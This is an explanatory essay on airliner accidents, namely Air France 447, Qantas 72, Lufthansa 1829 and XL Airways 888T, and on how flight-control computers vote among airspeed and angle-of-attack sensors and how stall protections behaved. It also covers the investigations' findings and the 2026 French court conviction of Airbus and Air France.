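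The right-seat pilot may have concluded that the aircraft was flying too fast. He reduced thrust shortly before the continuous stall warning, and 51 seconds after it began he said he had the impression that they "have speed", pulled the thrust levers back to idle and soon afterwards tried to extend the speedbrakes. Other cues could have supported that conclusion. An arrow on the airspeed scale predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes in the measured speed, which jumps upwards when an iced probe clears. The BEA calculated that the arrow on his side indicated acceleration around the time the stall warning began. The aircraft was also shaking. On an A330 such shaking, called buffet, happens only near a stall, but the pilots' training material also associated it with excessive speed.

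The pilot flying responded to the stall warning by selecting full thrust. Full thrust is a reasonable part of the response near the ground, but at 37,500 feet the engines could not overcome the drag, and only lowering the nose would have helped.

Noise made all of this harder. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning, an alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds, while the stall warning sounded for only two. Either pilot could have silenced the altitude alert by pressing the "Master Warning" button, which was not lit. At 2:10:47 one of them pressed the lit "Master Caution" button beside it, which did not silence the alert.

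The procedure for unreliable airspeed has the crew turn off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and fly a known combination of pitch and thrust, which requires no airspeed reading. In cruise, the pitch is about 5 degrees. Both pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and with no fault messages on the screen. Air France had also divided Airbus's procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, for faults that dangerously affected the flight, and a longer checklist. Neither pilot called for either part. They recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, but did not connect this with the procedure.

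### The warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It stopped as designed, because all three measured airspeeds had dropped below 60 knots, the speed below which the A330 treats all angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

The rule uses measured airspeed to indicate how much air is flowing past the angle-of-attack vanes. This works in normal flight, but in the stall the aircraft was falling at about 100 knots while still moving forwards, so plenty of air reached the vanes even though the pitot probes measured almost no airspeed. When the angle readings became invalid, the warning computer had nothing to compare with its threshold, so the stall warning stopped, and a pilot could not tell this from the warning stopping because the aircraft was no longer stalled.

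The cutoff also reversed the relation between the pilot's actions and the alarm:

1. The pilot pushes the stick forward and the nose comes down.
2. The angle of attack falls, and the measured airspeed rises above 60 knots.
3. The angles become valid again. They are still above 35 degrees, far beyond the stall, so the warning sounds.
4. The pilot pulls back, the angle of attack rises, the measured airspeed drops below 60 knots and the warning stops.

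The warning therefore returned when the pilots took the correct action and stopped when they took the wrong one. It started ten more times after 2:11:45, and at least twice the right-seat pilot responded by pulling back on the stick.

The cutoff of the stall warning cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the pilots had already failed to act on 54 seconds of continuous, correct warning. It matters more for the captain, who returned to the cockpit within seconds of the warning stopping and then heard it start and stop with no obvious pattern. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft by then, but suggested that a stall warning that never switches off might be useful when ice or particles disturb the airspeed measurements.

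The attitude display did not show the stall either. At the last recorded moment, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots. It was therefore descending at about 45 degrees to the horizontal while its nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon. Pitch alone would suggest a steep climb. Only the angle of attack directly distinguishes such a climb from a stalled descent, and the A330 did not display it.

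### The flight director bars came back pointing the wrong way

The flight director bars return automatically whenever two ADRs agree. On this flight, the measured speeds fell and recovered at different times, so the bars repeatedly disappeared and reappeared. When they reappeared during the climb, they no longer guided the pilot towards the cruising altitude.

| Bars visible | What the horizontal bar was set to follow |
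|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | A climb of 6,000 ft per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | A climb of 1,400 ft per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | A climb of 1,400 ft per minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | A climb of 1,400 ft per minute |

Nobody selected these climb rates as targets for the flight director. The aircraft had been climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute shortly before the first of them appeared, so the new target was apparently set from an accidental climb when the flight director bars returned. A small line of text at the top of the display shows the active mode, but neither pilot read it out.

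The longest period in which the flight director bars reappeared covers the entry into the stall. An aircraft losing speed has to keep raising its nose to hold a climb rate, so the horizontal bar indicated a nose-up target for nearly all of the 54 seconds of stall warning. The right-seat pilot kept the aircraft symbol close to the bar and on average slightly above it. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced him. They are green and sit in the middle of the display, and because they vanish when the data are invalid, a pilot has reason to trust them when they reappear.

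It is still an inference that the pilot flying followed the flight director bars. The recorders did not store the bars' position, so the investigators had to recalculate it, and neither pilot mentioned the bars. At 2:10:26, when the bars' guidance first called for a climb, they at least briefly indicated that he should lower the nose, and his inputs were consistent with that too. He may have been following the bars throughout, or his inputs may have happened to match them.

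### What the BEA concluded

Almost everything on the aircraft worked as designed. The computers detected the false airspeeds and shut off the functions that depended on them. The engines responded to the thrust levers, and the control surfaces to the sidesticks, until impact.

The automatic trim also worked as designed, but the result was unhelpful. It adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the elevators do not have to hold a constant deflection. As the right-seat pilot kept pulling after 2:10:51, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The A330's abnormal attitudes law would have stopped the trim, but it was never triggered. Because the PRIMs had rejected all three ADRs, only inertial data such as the bank angle could trigger it, and those values never reached the limits.

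The pilots also clearly contributed to the accident. They did not apply the airspeed procedure, they let the aircraft climb until it could no longer fly, and they never identified the stall. The BEA asked whether another crew would have done the same at each step. It considered surprise at the disconnection normal for any crew, and found the initial pull on the stick excessive but fairly easy to understand. Other crews had also dismissed brief stall warnings, so the BEA considered the lack of reaction to the first two likely to happen again. It found no such general explanation for the persistent nose-up inputs.

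The accident report describes both the chain of events and the conditions that made it possible. The probes iced over, the crew made nose-up inputs and did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and they did not recognise the stall that followed. The pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the airspeed procedure. The cockpit did not clearly display the disagreement between airspeed readings, and the stall warning had no visual confirmation once the limit speeds had disappeared from the speed scale. Reports from earlier flights had led to better probes, but nobody had used those reports to discover that crews were not applying the procedure.

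The BEA also questioned the safety case. The industry had classified the loss of airspeed data as a "major" failure, which assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure, with each step depending on the one before. When the right-seat pilot lost control of the flight path, this took up the attention that both pilots needed for the diagnosis. The planned defences all failed together in a common-cause failure, because several of them relied on the crew.

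The investigation produced 41 recommendations, many of them about flight recorders and search and rescue. Those directly related to the stall included a call for compulsory, regular practice in manual flying, the approach to a stall and recovery from it, including at high altitude. The BEA also asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit. It asked EASA to study the composition of high-altitude clouds and revise the certification criteria based on the results, because most of the known airspeed failures had happened in conditions that the existing criteria did not cover.

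### Who was responsible?

Safety investigations do not assign blame, so that question went to the French courts, which took 17 years to reach a conviction. According to the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019. The appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. Prosecutors appealed ten days later. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

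Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court, which acquitted the companies, accepted that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but found no indisputable causal link between these and the crash. The appeal court held that the companies' negligence had certainly contributed to the crash, though indirectly. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults behind the conviction, four for Airbus and two for Air France. Most have a counterpart in the safety investigation.

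| Company | Fault found by the Cour d'appel de Paris | Related finding by the BEA |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds | The cockpit did not clearly display the airspeed disagreement |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure introduced before the accident | Training gave pilots very little exposure to stalls |
| Airbus | Underestimated the failure by keeping it classed as "major" | The assumptions behind that class did not hold in this accident |
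| Airbus | Slow to inform airlines about ice-crystal blockages | Crews did not count iced probes among the risks of cruise |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training for this failure | No high-altitude training in the airspeed procedure or manual flying |
| Air France | Made too little use of its crews' reports from 2008 and 2009 | Feedback did not reveal that crews were not applying the procedure |

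The court reasoned that the next severity class up, "hazardous", would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. Keeping the lower class also prevented EASA from ordering changes to procedures and training. EASA had reviewed the icing events itself, confirmed the severity class and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Air France had begun to replace its probes anyway and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

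Causation is the hard part of the case, and the cockpit recording contains evidence for both sides. A message about the airspeeds would have repeated what the pilots had already said aloud at 2:10:16. It could still have helped, because they had not connected the problem to the procedure, and because naming a single cause might have spared them from searching through the other messages. Likewise, a stall recovery procedure is of little use to pilots who do not know they are stalling, but training in it might have taught them to recognise the stall. The court also relied on expert evidence that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, about its height when the captain returned, which is a more optimistic assessment than the safety investigation's.

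The defence had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident, breaking any causal link to Air France and Airbus. The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this argument outright, finding that the case file did not support it. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the judges called the two companies "solely and entirely responsible".

On the day of the ruling, Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and noted that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions. Air France is also appealing, arguing that earlier proceedings had twice dismissed its criminal liability, according to RTTNews' *French court rules Air France and Airbus guilty in 2009 plane crash*. The SNPL, the French airline pilots' union, welcomed the conviction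 as a major decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used this accident as an example of what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

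The court rejected a defence that blamed the whole accident on the three dead pilots, which closely fits Elish's description. The conviction shows that a court can extend blame beyond the operator. It hardly refutes Elish, who claims that blame tends to fall on the operator, and earlier rulings in 2019 and 2023 had favoured the companies. The fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died.

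Whatever its purpose in law, "solely and entirely" is hard to reconcile with the flight data. Elish's argument is strongest where the operator had little real control. The right-seat pilot was struggling to control roll under an unfamiliar control law in turbulence, but he had full control of pitch, and the aircraft would have stayed close to its altitude for that first minute if he had left the stick alone.

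## Why did Qantas 72 pitch down when only one of its three air data units was faulty?

Eight months before Air France 447 lost its stall protection, the same protection pushed the nose down on another A330, Qantas flight 72, in level cruise because one ADIRU was sending an angle of attack that was far too high. The other two were working, and the PRIMs received all three angles. The PRIMs' rules for comparing the angles could handle almost any fault in a single unit, but not two short spikes with a particular spacing.

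### Two dives in clear weather

The flight left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to the ATSB, it was cruising at 37,000 feet in smooth air when, at 12:40:26 local time, ADIRU 1 began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, for all its flight parameters. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, each for only a moment, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain used those to fly.

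The ADIRU had marked its inertial data invalid but the false air data valid, so the crew saw a fault message for the inertial part of the unit and none for the air data part. Before the dive, no message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The flight recorder registered −0.80 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity, so loose people and objects there fell towards the ceiling at four-fifths of the normal acceleration of gravity. The acceleration at the back of the cabin was probably beyond −1.2 g. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling.

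The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and had lost 690 feet by the time he stopped the descent. In a second, milder dive at 12:45:08, the aircraft reached 3.5 degrees nose-down and lost 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed at 13:32.

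### Why the PRIMs averaged two vanes

The PRIMs use the median for most ADIRU parameters, including airspeed. A median would also have made the angle-of-attack spikes harmless, but the PRIMs handled angle of attack differently because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right, so the two right-hand vanes can agree with each other and still be wrong when the aircraft slips sideways.

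The PRIMs used the average of AOA 1 and AOA 2, and normally used AOA 3 only to check them, because a sideslip affects the left and right vanes differently. For example, if the true angle is 3 degrees, the left vane might read 4 and both right vanes 2. The average of one left and one right vane is then 3, while the median of all three is 2.

Because an average only halves an error, Airbus added four rules:

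1. **Rate limit.** The averaged angle can change only gradually, so a sudden jump has little immediate effect.
2. **Hold.** If AOA 1 or AOA 2 deviates from the median of all three by more than a threshold, the PRIMs ignore the current readings and keep using the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
3. **Rejection.** If any of the three deviates by more than a threshold for over one second, the PRIMs reject its ADR for the rest of the flight and average the remaining two angles.
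4. **Readmission.** When the hold ends, the PRIMs take the current average of the two angles in use. For this one sample they apply no rate limit and do not check whether either angle is far from the median.

Airbus told the ATSB that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could safely fly on an old angle-of-attack value while manoeuvring. The designers therefore made the PRIMs readmit data after each hold, taking a new sample before another hold could begin. They probably left out the rate limit for a similar reason, since the true angle might have changed during the hold and the controls would need to catch up.

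The timing also keeps errors from any single disturbance out of the unchecked sample. If the disturbance lasts longer than a second, the PRIMs have already rejected the faulty ADR by the time the hold ends. If it is shorter, it ends at least 0.2 seconds before the hold does.

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

If a second spike is present when the hold ends, and neither spike lasts a full second, the PRIMs reject nothing and the unchecked sample includes the false angle. According to the ATSB, the spike that caused the first dive was 50.6 degrees, while the real angle was 2.3 degrees. The example below assumes that both spikes were the same size. AOA 3 reads 2.3 degrees throughout.

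| Time after first spike begins | AOA 1 | AOA 2 | Angle used by the PRIMs | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Average |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Hold begins |
| Less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Hold continues, first spike over |
| Just before 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Hold continues, second spike under way |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° | One unchecked average |
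| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° | Average with rate limit |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually to 2.3° | Average with rate limit |

The second spike had started during the hold, so it did not trigger another hold. Another would hardly have helped, because the last accepted angle was now 26 degrees.

An angle-of-attack value of 26 degrees activated two functions. High-angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and anti-pitch-up compensation added 6 degrees. The compensation exists because the tips of a swept wing can stall first at high Mach numbers, which moves the lift forward and tends to raise the nose. It works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear retracted, and Qantas 72 was cruising at Mach 0.82. The total of 10 degrees matches the elevator movement in the flight recorder data.

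Averaging may have made the dive worse than using the raw value would have. If the PRIMs calculate an angle outside the range from −10 to +30 degrees, they revert to alternate law, which has no high-angle-of-attack protection. The raw 50.6 degrees was outside that range, but its average with a correct reading was inside it. With AOA 2 at 2.3 degrees, AOA 1 would have had to exceed 57.7 degrees for the average to pass 30.

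The rate limit, which normally keeps errors out of the calculated angle, also prolonged the dive by slowing the removal of an error that had already entered it. The second spike affected the average for only about 0.4 seconds, but the calculated angle took longer to come down, and both functions stayed active until it fell below their thresholds. This took about 1.8 seconds in all, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch.

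Airbus reconstructed this sequence by running simulations to find a pattern of spikes that would produce the recorded elevator movements. The recorder had captured spikes of 50.6 degrees at about the time of both dives. Airbus first established that the elevators alone explained the aircraft's motion, which ruled out turbulence, and that the captain's stick inputs did not explain the elevator movements. It then varied the length of the second spike until the simulation matched the recording. The evidence is strong for the first dive, because a simple two-spike pattern reproduces the elevator movement and the limits of the two functions add up to the recorded 10 degrees. Reproducing the second dive took at least four spikes and two holds, so a different pattern could more easily fit equally well.

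### Why the second dive was milder

The A330's design also protects against faulty flight control computers. Each PRIM contains two channels with separate processors. The command channel calculates what the control surfaces should do, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so a coding mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

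However, both teams worked from the same flawed specification, so both channels calculated a nose-down command from the false angle. The channels disagreed slightly, but only because their clocks were not synchronised. They sampled the ADIRUs at slightly different moments, so their holds began and ended at slightly different times. The resulting mismatch between the elevator positions lasted long enough for PRIM 1 to register a fault in itself.

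| Time | Event | Master computer | Computer moving the elevators | Control law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:42:27 | First dive begins | PRIM 1 | PRIM 1 | Normal |
| 12:42:29 | PRIM 1 loses its pitch function | PRIM 3 | PRIM 2 | Normal |
| 12:42:30 | PRIM 3 registers a fault and drops out | PRIM 2 | PRIM 2 | Normal |
| 12:44:31 | Crew resets PRIM 3, as the screen instructs | PRIM 2 | PRIM 2 | Normal |
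| 12:45:08 | Second dive begins | PRIM 2 | PRIM 2 | Normal |
| 12:45:09 | PRIM 2 loses its pitch function | PRIM 3 | Secondary computer 1 | Normal |
| 12:45:10 | PRIM 3 drops out again | PRIM 1 | Secondary computer 1 | Alternate |

The master computer calculates the commands for all the control surfaces, and the other computers help carry them out. Replacing the master did not help because the next PRIM ran the same algorithm on the same data from ADIRU 1. By the end of the second dive, the role had returned to PRIM 1, which had already lost its pitch function and could not act as master in normal law. The aircraft therefore reverted to alternate law.

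The reversion to alternate law cancelled the 4 degrees of elevator from the high-angle-of-attack protection. The anti-pitch-up compensation also works in alternate law, so its 6 degrees remained, which fits the recorded maximum of 5.4 degrees. The sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, longer than in the first dive, but the aircraft pitched down less.

On Qantas 72, unlike Air France 447, the change to alternate law removed a protection that was acting on false data. The aircraft reverted because small timing differences had disabled one computer after another, not because the PRIMs had identified the false angle of attack. AOA 1 was still in use during the second dive. The same series of faults also disabled automatic trim, so the captain trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

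### How the flaw entered the design

Airbus originally gave the A330 and A340 the earlier A320's angle-of-attack algorithm, which had no hold. In December 1991, during an A340 test flight, both right-hand vanes were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected ADR 1, the only unit with a correct angle. Airbus responded with a redesigned algorithm that introduced the 1.2-second hold and the unchecked sample after it.

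Airbus put the new version through its usual reviews, simulations and tests. The safety assessment correctly identified the danger of a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous". But the only cause it listed was the simultaneous failure of two ADRs, which Airbus judged extremely improbable. Airbus had also considered single-unit failures, including spikes, and concluded that the algorithm could handle them all.

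That conclusion was based on two assumptions. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes could occur on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The ADIRU's manufacturer had not included a long series of undetected spikes in its list of ways the unit could fail.

As a rough calculation, suppose each spike lasts 0.4 seconds. If two spikes occur at random moments in a five-hour flight, the chance that one is present exactly 1.2 seconds after the other began is about 1 in 22,500. If a faulty unit instead produces a spike every ten seconds on average, about 4% of the 1.2-second holds will end during another spike, and the first bad sample should arrive within about four minutes. On Qantas 72 it arrived after two minutes. Treating spikes as isolated events is reasonable when each has a separate cause, but a single fault can produce hundreds of them.

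Airbus developed the flight control software carefully. It wrote the requirements in a formal graphical language that could generate much of the code automatically, and the final safety assessment of the flight control system ran to over 2,000 pages. These methods are good at ensuring that software matches its specification, and the software on Qantas 72 did, so the flaw was in the specification itself. Airbus reproduced the dives with a simulation tool from the aircraft's original development, so engineers in the early 1990s could apparently have found the flaw if they had tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. But they had many parameters to test, and Airbus pointed out that nobody can simulate every combination of inputs to a system this complex.

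Outside review was also unlikely to find the problem. The European regulator told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at such a change unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem. A revised industry software standard, DO-178B, came out in December 1992, the month the first A340 received its certificate. It called for developers to work out how incoming data from other systems could fail, but did not specify which kinds of failure to consider.

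### Readmitting a suspect sensor

Holding the last good angle-of-attack value is a sensible response to a brief disturbance, because in steady cruise the angle changes little in a second. But the held value becomes less reliable as the aircraft manoeuvres, and eventually the computers need a new one. It is hard to decide whether to accept that new value from the sensor that caused the hold.

After each hold, the A330's algorithm started using AOA 1 again without checking it, no matter how often it had already deviated. The one-second limit applied to each deviation separately, so a unit could send spikes for minutes without being rejected. By contrast, ten seconds of bad data during a sudden loss of airspeed can leave the A330 in alternate law until landing.

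Comparing the new sample with the median would have exposed the error, because 50.6 degrees was far from the other two readings. If a sample failed this check, extending the hold would exceed the 1.2-second limit, but the PRIMs could average AOA 2 and AOA 3, as they do after a permanent rejection. That would have given 2.3 degrees. Both vanes are on the right, so the average could be wrong in a sideslip, but probably by far less than 24 degrees.

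Another option is to count the deviations and reject a sensor after several within a short time. This would catch a unit that fails intermittently, even if each spike is brief. But a few harmless disturbances could also remove a healthy sensor for the rest of the flight, leaving only two.

Airbus issued procedures for crews soon after the accident and later redesigned the algorithm to prevent a repeat. It also reviewed how the A330 and A340 process other ADIRU data. According to the ATSB, this review found further weaknesses in handling multiple spikes, but none was significant, and all arose only when one ADIRU was already unavailable. The A320 and A380 had no comparable problem with angle of attack because their algorithms did not use a hold.

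### Was the failure rare enough?

Qantas 72 was the only known flight on which this flaw caused a dive in the 28 million hours that the A330 and A340 had flown by 2009, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours. Although the design error injured at least 119 people, that rate is within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. It exceeds Airbus's own target for this failure, which was the stricter limit of one per billion flight hours.

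One event is a weak basis for estimating a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion to one in 5 million flight hours, and its upper end would exceed the limit for a hazardous failure.

The calculation also depends on the failure being classed as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The ATSB accepted this classification, and the evidence for it is fairly good. A dive is most dangerous near the ground, but below 500 feet the high-angle-of-attack protection acts only after the angle has been too high for two seconds, and the PRIMs would reject a faulty ADR before then. The anti-pitch-up compensation is inactive at approach speeds. When Airbus simulated the failure just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

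Much of the safety record came from the reliability of the ADIRUs rather than from the algorithm. Investigators know of only three occasions when this model of ADIRU produced such spikes, in over 128 million hours of operation, and one of them led to a dive. Three cases are too few to estimate the odds, but they suggest that an upset was not a remote possibility once a unit had failed this way.

### Where did the spikes come from?

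The ATSB found that many of the spikes probably arose when the ADIRU's processor attached the label of one parameter to the value of another. The receiving computers could then read another parameter's value as an angle of attack. The unit's self-tests did not check for this kind of error. The fault persisted until the unit was switched off, and the unit worked normally after a restart.

Nobody has established why the labels and values became mixed up. Investigators thought it unlikely that the cause was a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth. They could neither confirm nor rule out a single event effect, in which a high-energy particle from the atmosphere strikes a chip and disrupts its operation.

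All three known cases involved Qantas A330s, but the investigation found nothing in the airline's operation or maintenance to explain this. Two of them, in September 2006 and October 2008, involved the same ADIRU on the same aircraft. Failures were so rare across the whole fleet that this is unlikely to be a coincidence, which supports the ATSB's view that some units had a slight hardware weakness. Like the rest of the industry, Qantas normally left a unit on the aircraft if it passed its tests, which a unit with an intermittent fault can do. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, later modified this ADIRU model to detect such errors better, but could do little to prevent them without knowing the exact mechanism.

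Particle strikes also became the main suspected cause after a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise on 30 October 2025. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes American investigation records. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) attributed the event to a vulnerability to solar flares in one software version of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls pitch on the A320, and told airlines to return to the previous version before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The suspected corruption was in a flight control computer, not in the air data, so comparing the ADIRUs better would not have caught it. The cause is still unproven, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive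 2026-0134* (2026) describes the ELAC malfunction as only a possible contributing factor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that the new software added a function whose output the other channels did not cross-check.

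## What happens when the voting picks the wrong sensor?

On Qantas 72, the two healthy units could have outvoted the faulty one if the algorithm had allowed it. Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, lost about 4,000 feet over northern Spain in November 2014 after two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at nearly the same angle. Voting could not help in that case because the only working vane looked like the faulty one.

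### Two against one

In the A320 family, which includes the A321, the pitch computers (ELACs) compare each vane's angle with the mean of all three. If one angle differs too much from the mean, they reject the ADR that supplied it. Suppose two vanes stick at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees while the third correctly reads 2 degrees. The mean is then 3.6 degrees, which is 0.6 and 1.0 degrees from the stuck vanes but 1.6 degrees from the healthy one.

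When two of three sensors give the same false value, the correct one is twice as far from the mean as either of them. Any threshold tight enough to reject the false pair would reject the correct sensor too. Taking the median also fails, for example when two pitot probes ice up together.

Majority voting therefore relies on single failures being much more common than matching double ones. In an invented example, each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. One sensor then fails alone on about 3 flights in 10,000, and two fail independently on about 3 in 100 million. When the sensors split two against one, the majority is right at least 10,000 times for each time it is wrong. If a common cause, such as trapped water, also freezes two vanes at similar angles on 1 flight in 100,000, the odds drop to about 30 to 1, even though this cause is ten times rarer than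 the failure of any particular sensor.

### How Lufthansa 1829 lost 4,000 feet

The flight left Bilbao in the rain at 7:48 with 109 people on board, according to the interim report of the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). About eight minutes later, near 19,500 feet and at −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 froze. The recorder then showed a constant 4.2 degrees from one and 4.6 from the other. Those angles were presumably about right for the climb, so at first the readings did not conflict.

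The angle at which the high-angle-of-attack protection activates falls as Mach number rises, so the threshold fell toward the frozen readings as the aircraft accelerated. The captain noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed display was growing unusually fast. The first officer reduced the rate of climb to gain speed. This was a sensible response to the display, but the extra speed lowered the threshold further.

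He then disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot engaged, the protection activates only when the angle is one degree above the threshold, but in manual flight it activates at the threshold. At Mach 0.675 the threshold was 4.2 degrees and the computers were using a value of about 4.5 degrees, so the protection activated at once.

While this protection is active, the sidestick commands an angle of attack. Releasing the stick commands the threshold angle, and holding it fully back commands a higher maximum, which was 5.8 degrees at that moment. The computers lowered the nose to reduce the measured angle from 4.5 degrees to the commanded angle, but the reading was frozen and did not change as the nose dropped. The pitch went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down, and the descent rate reached 4,000 feet per minute.

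About 45 seconds after the disconnection, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, by then flying at Mach 0.79. He had to hold the stick about two-thirds back to stay level, because both the threshold and the maximum had fallen as the Mach number rose. If the maximum had fallen below the frozen reading, no stick position could have stopped the dive. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) describes this as the worst case.

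The ELACs rejected ADR 3, the only correct source, at 8:04:54, about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. This did not start the dive, because the ELACs, like the A330's PRIMs, had been using only the first two vanes all along, with the third as a check. That check led them to reject ADR 3 only once the true angle of attack had moved well away from 4.5 degrees.

### Switching off good computers to regain control

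The crew found no procedure for their situation. The autopilots would not engage. The trim would not move further nose-up because the protection prevents nose-up trim beyond its position when the protection activates. Restarting two other flight control computers changed nothing.

The pilots exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. A maintenance display showed a fault message naming vane 3, and the technicians suggested switching off ADR 3 if necessary. The crew did so at 8:36. It made no difference, because the ELACs were already ignoring that unit, so they turned it back on.

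At 8:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 8:11, so the data had been available for 41 minutes. At 8:59 the crew switched off ADR 2. This left the ELACs with only ADR 1, and the change to alternate law removed the protection. The pilots could then release the stick after about 54 minutes of continuous back pressure. Automatic trim and the autopilot worked again, and the flight landed safely at 9:49.

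Airbus turned this remedy into a crew procedure on 8 December 2014, and EASA (2014) made it compulsory the next day with an emergency directive. According to AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), crews had to keep one ADR on and turn off the other two. With only one source, the computers cannot vote and they give up the protection, so crews do not have to work out which vanes have frozen. There was still a risk of false stall warnings, presumably because the ADR left on could have a frozen vane.

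On aircraft later fitted with better sensors and software, applying the procedure by mistake would add to the crew's workload and could reduce their control of the aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2020) therefore ordered airlines to remove it from the manuals of modified A330s and A340s.

### Better vanes and better monitoring

The manufacturer examined all three vanes with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage, but ice would leave no such trace. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the jamming to water that froze under the slinger, a part of the vane, and notes that the aircraft pitched down as designed.

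EASA found that the type of sensor on the Lufthansa aircraft, made by UTC Aerospace, appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than Thales's latest model, which was designed to cope better with heavy rain. EASA required airlines to fit Thales sensors in the captain's and first officer's positions.

The regulators also required new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) covered an ELAC version with improved monitoring for blocked vanes, which was estimated to cost up to $10.3 million for 1,250 American aircraft. On the A330, the first improved version still missed some blockages, so EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0246R1* (2018) required another version.

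The directives do not explain how the new monitoring works. One possible method is to compare each vane's current reading with its own recent readings. A working vane moves at least slightly in a manoeuvre, so a reading that stays constant through a turn is suspicious even if another vane gives the same reading. This check needs no majority, but it is weak in smooth cruise, when a healthy vane also barely moves.

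### The same frozen angle at low speed

Six years before the Lufthansa flight, almost identical frozen angles had the opposite effect on an A320 and led to the deaths of all seven people on board. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* describes XL Airways Germany flight 888T, on 27 November 2008, as a flight to check the aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. FlightGlobal reported that a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the vanes, and that at least two of them took in water.

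The water froze inside the sensors at about 32,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In a case study of the crash, James Albright writes that vanes 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The pilots did not notice. Air traffic control would not let them carry out all their planned checks, and they later improvised one at low altitude, slowing the aircraft to demonstrate that the protection would keep it from stalling.

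| | XL Airways 888T | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen angles | 4.2° and 3.8° | 4.2° and 4.6° |
| Speed | Low and falling | Mach 0.675 and rising |
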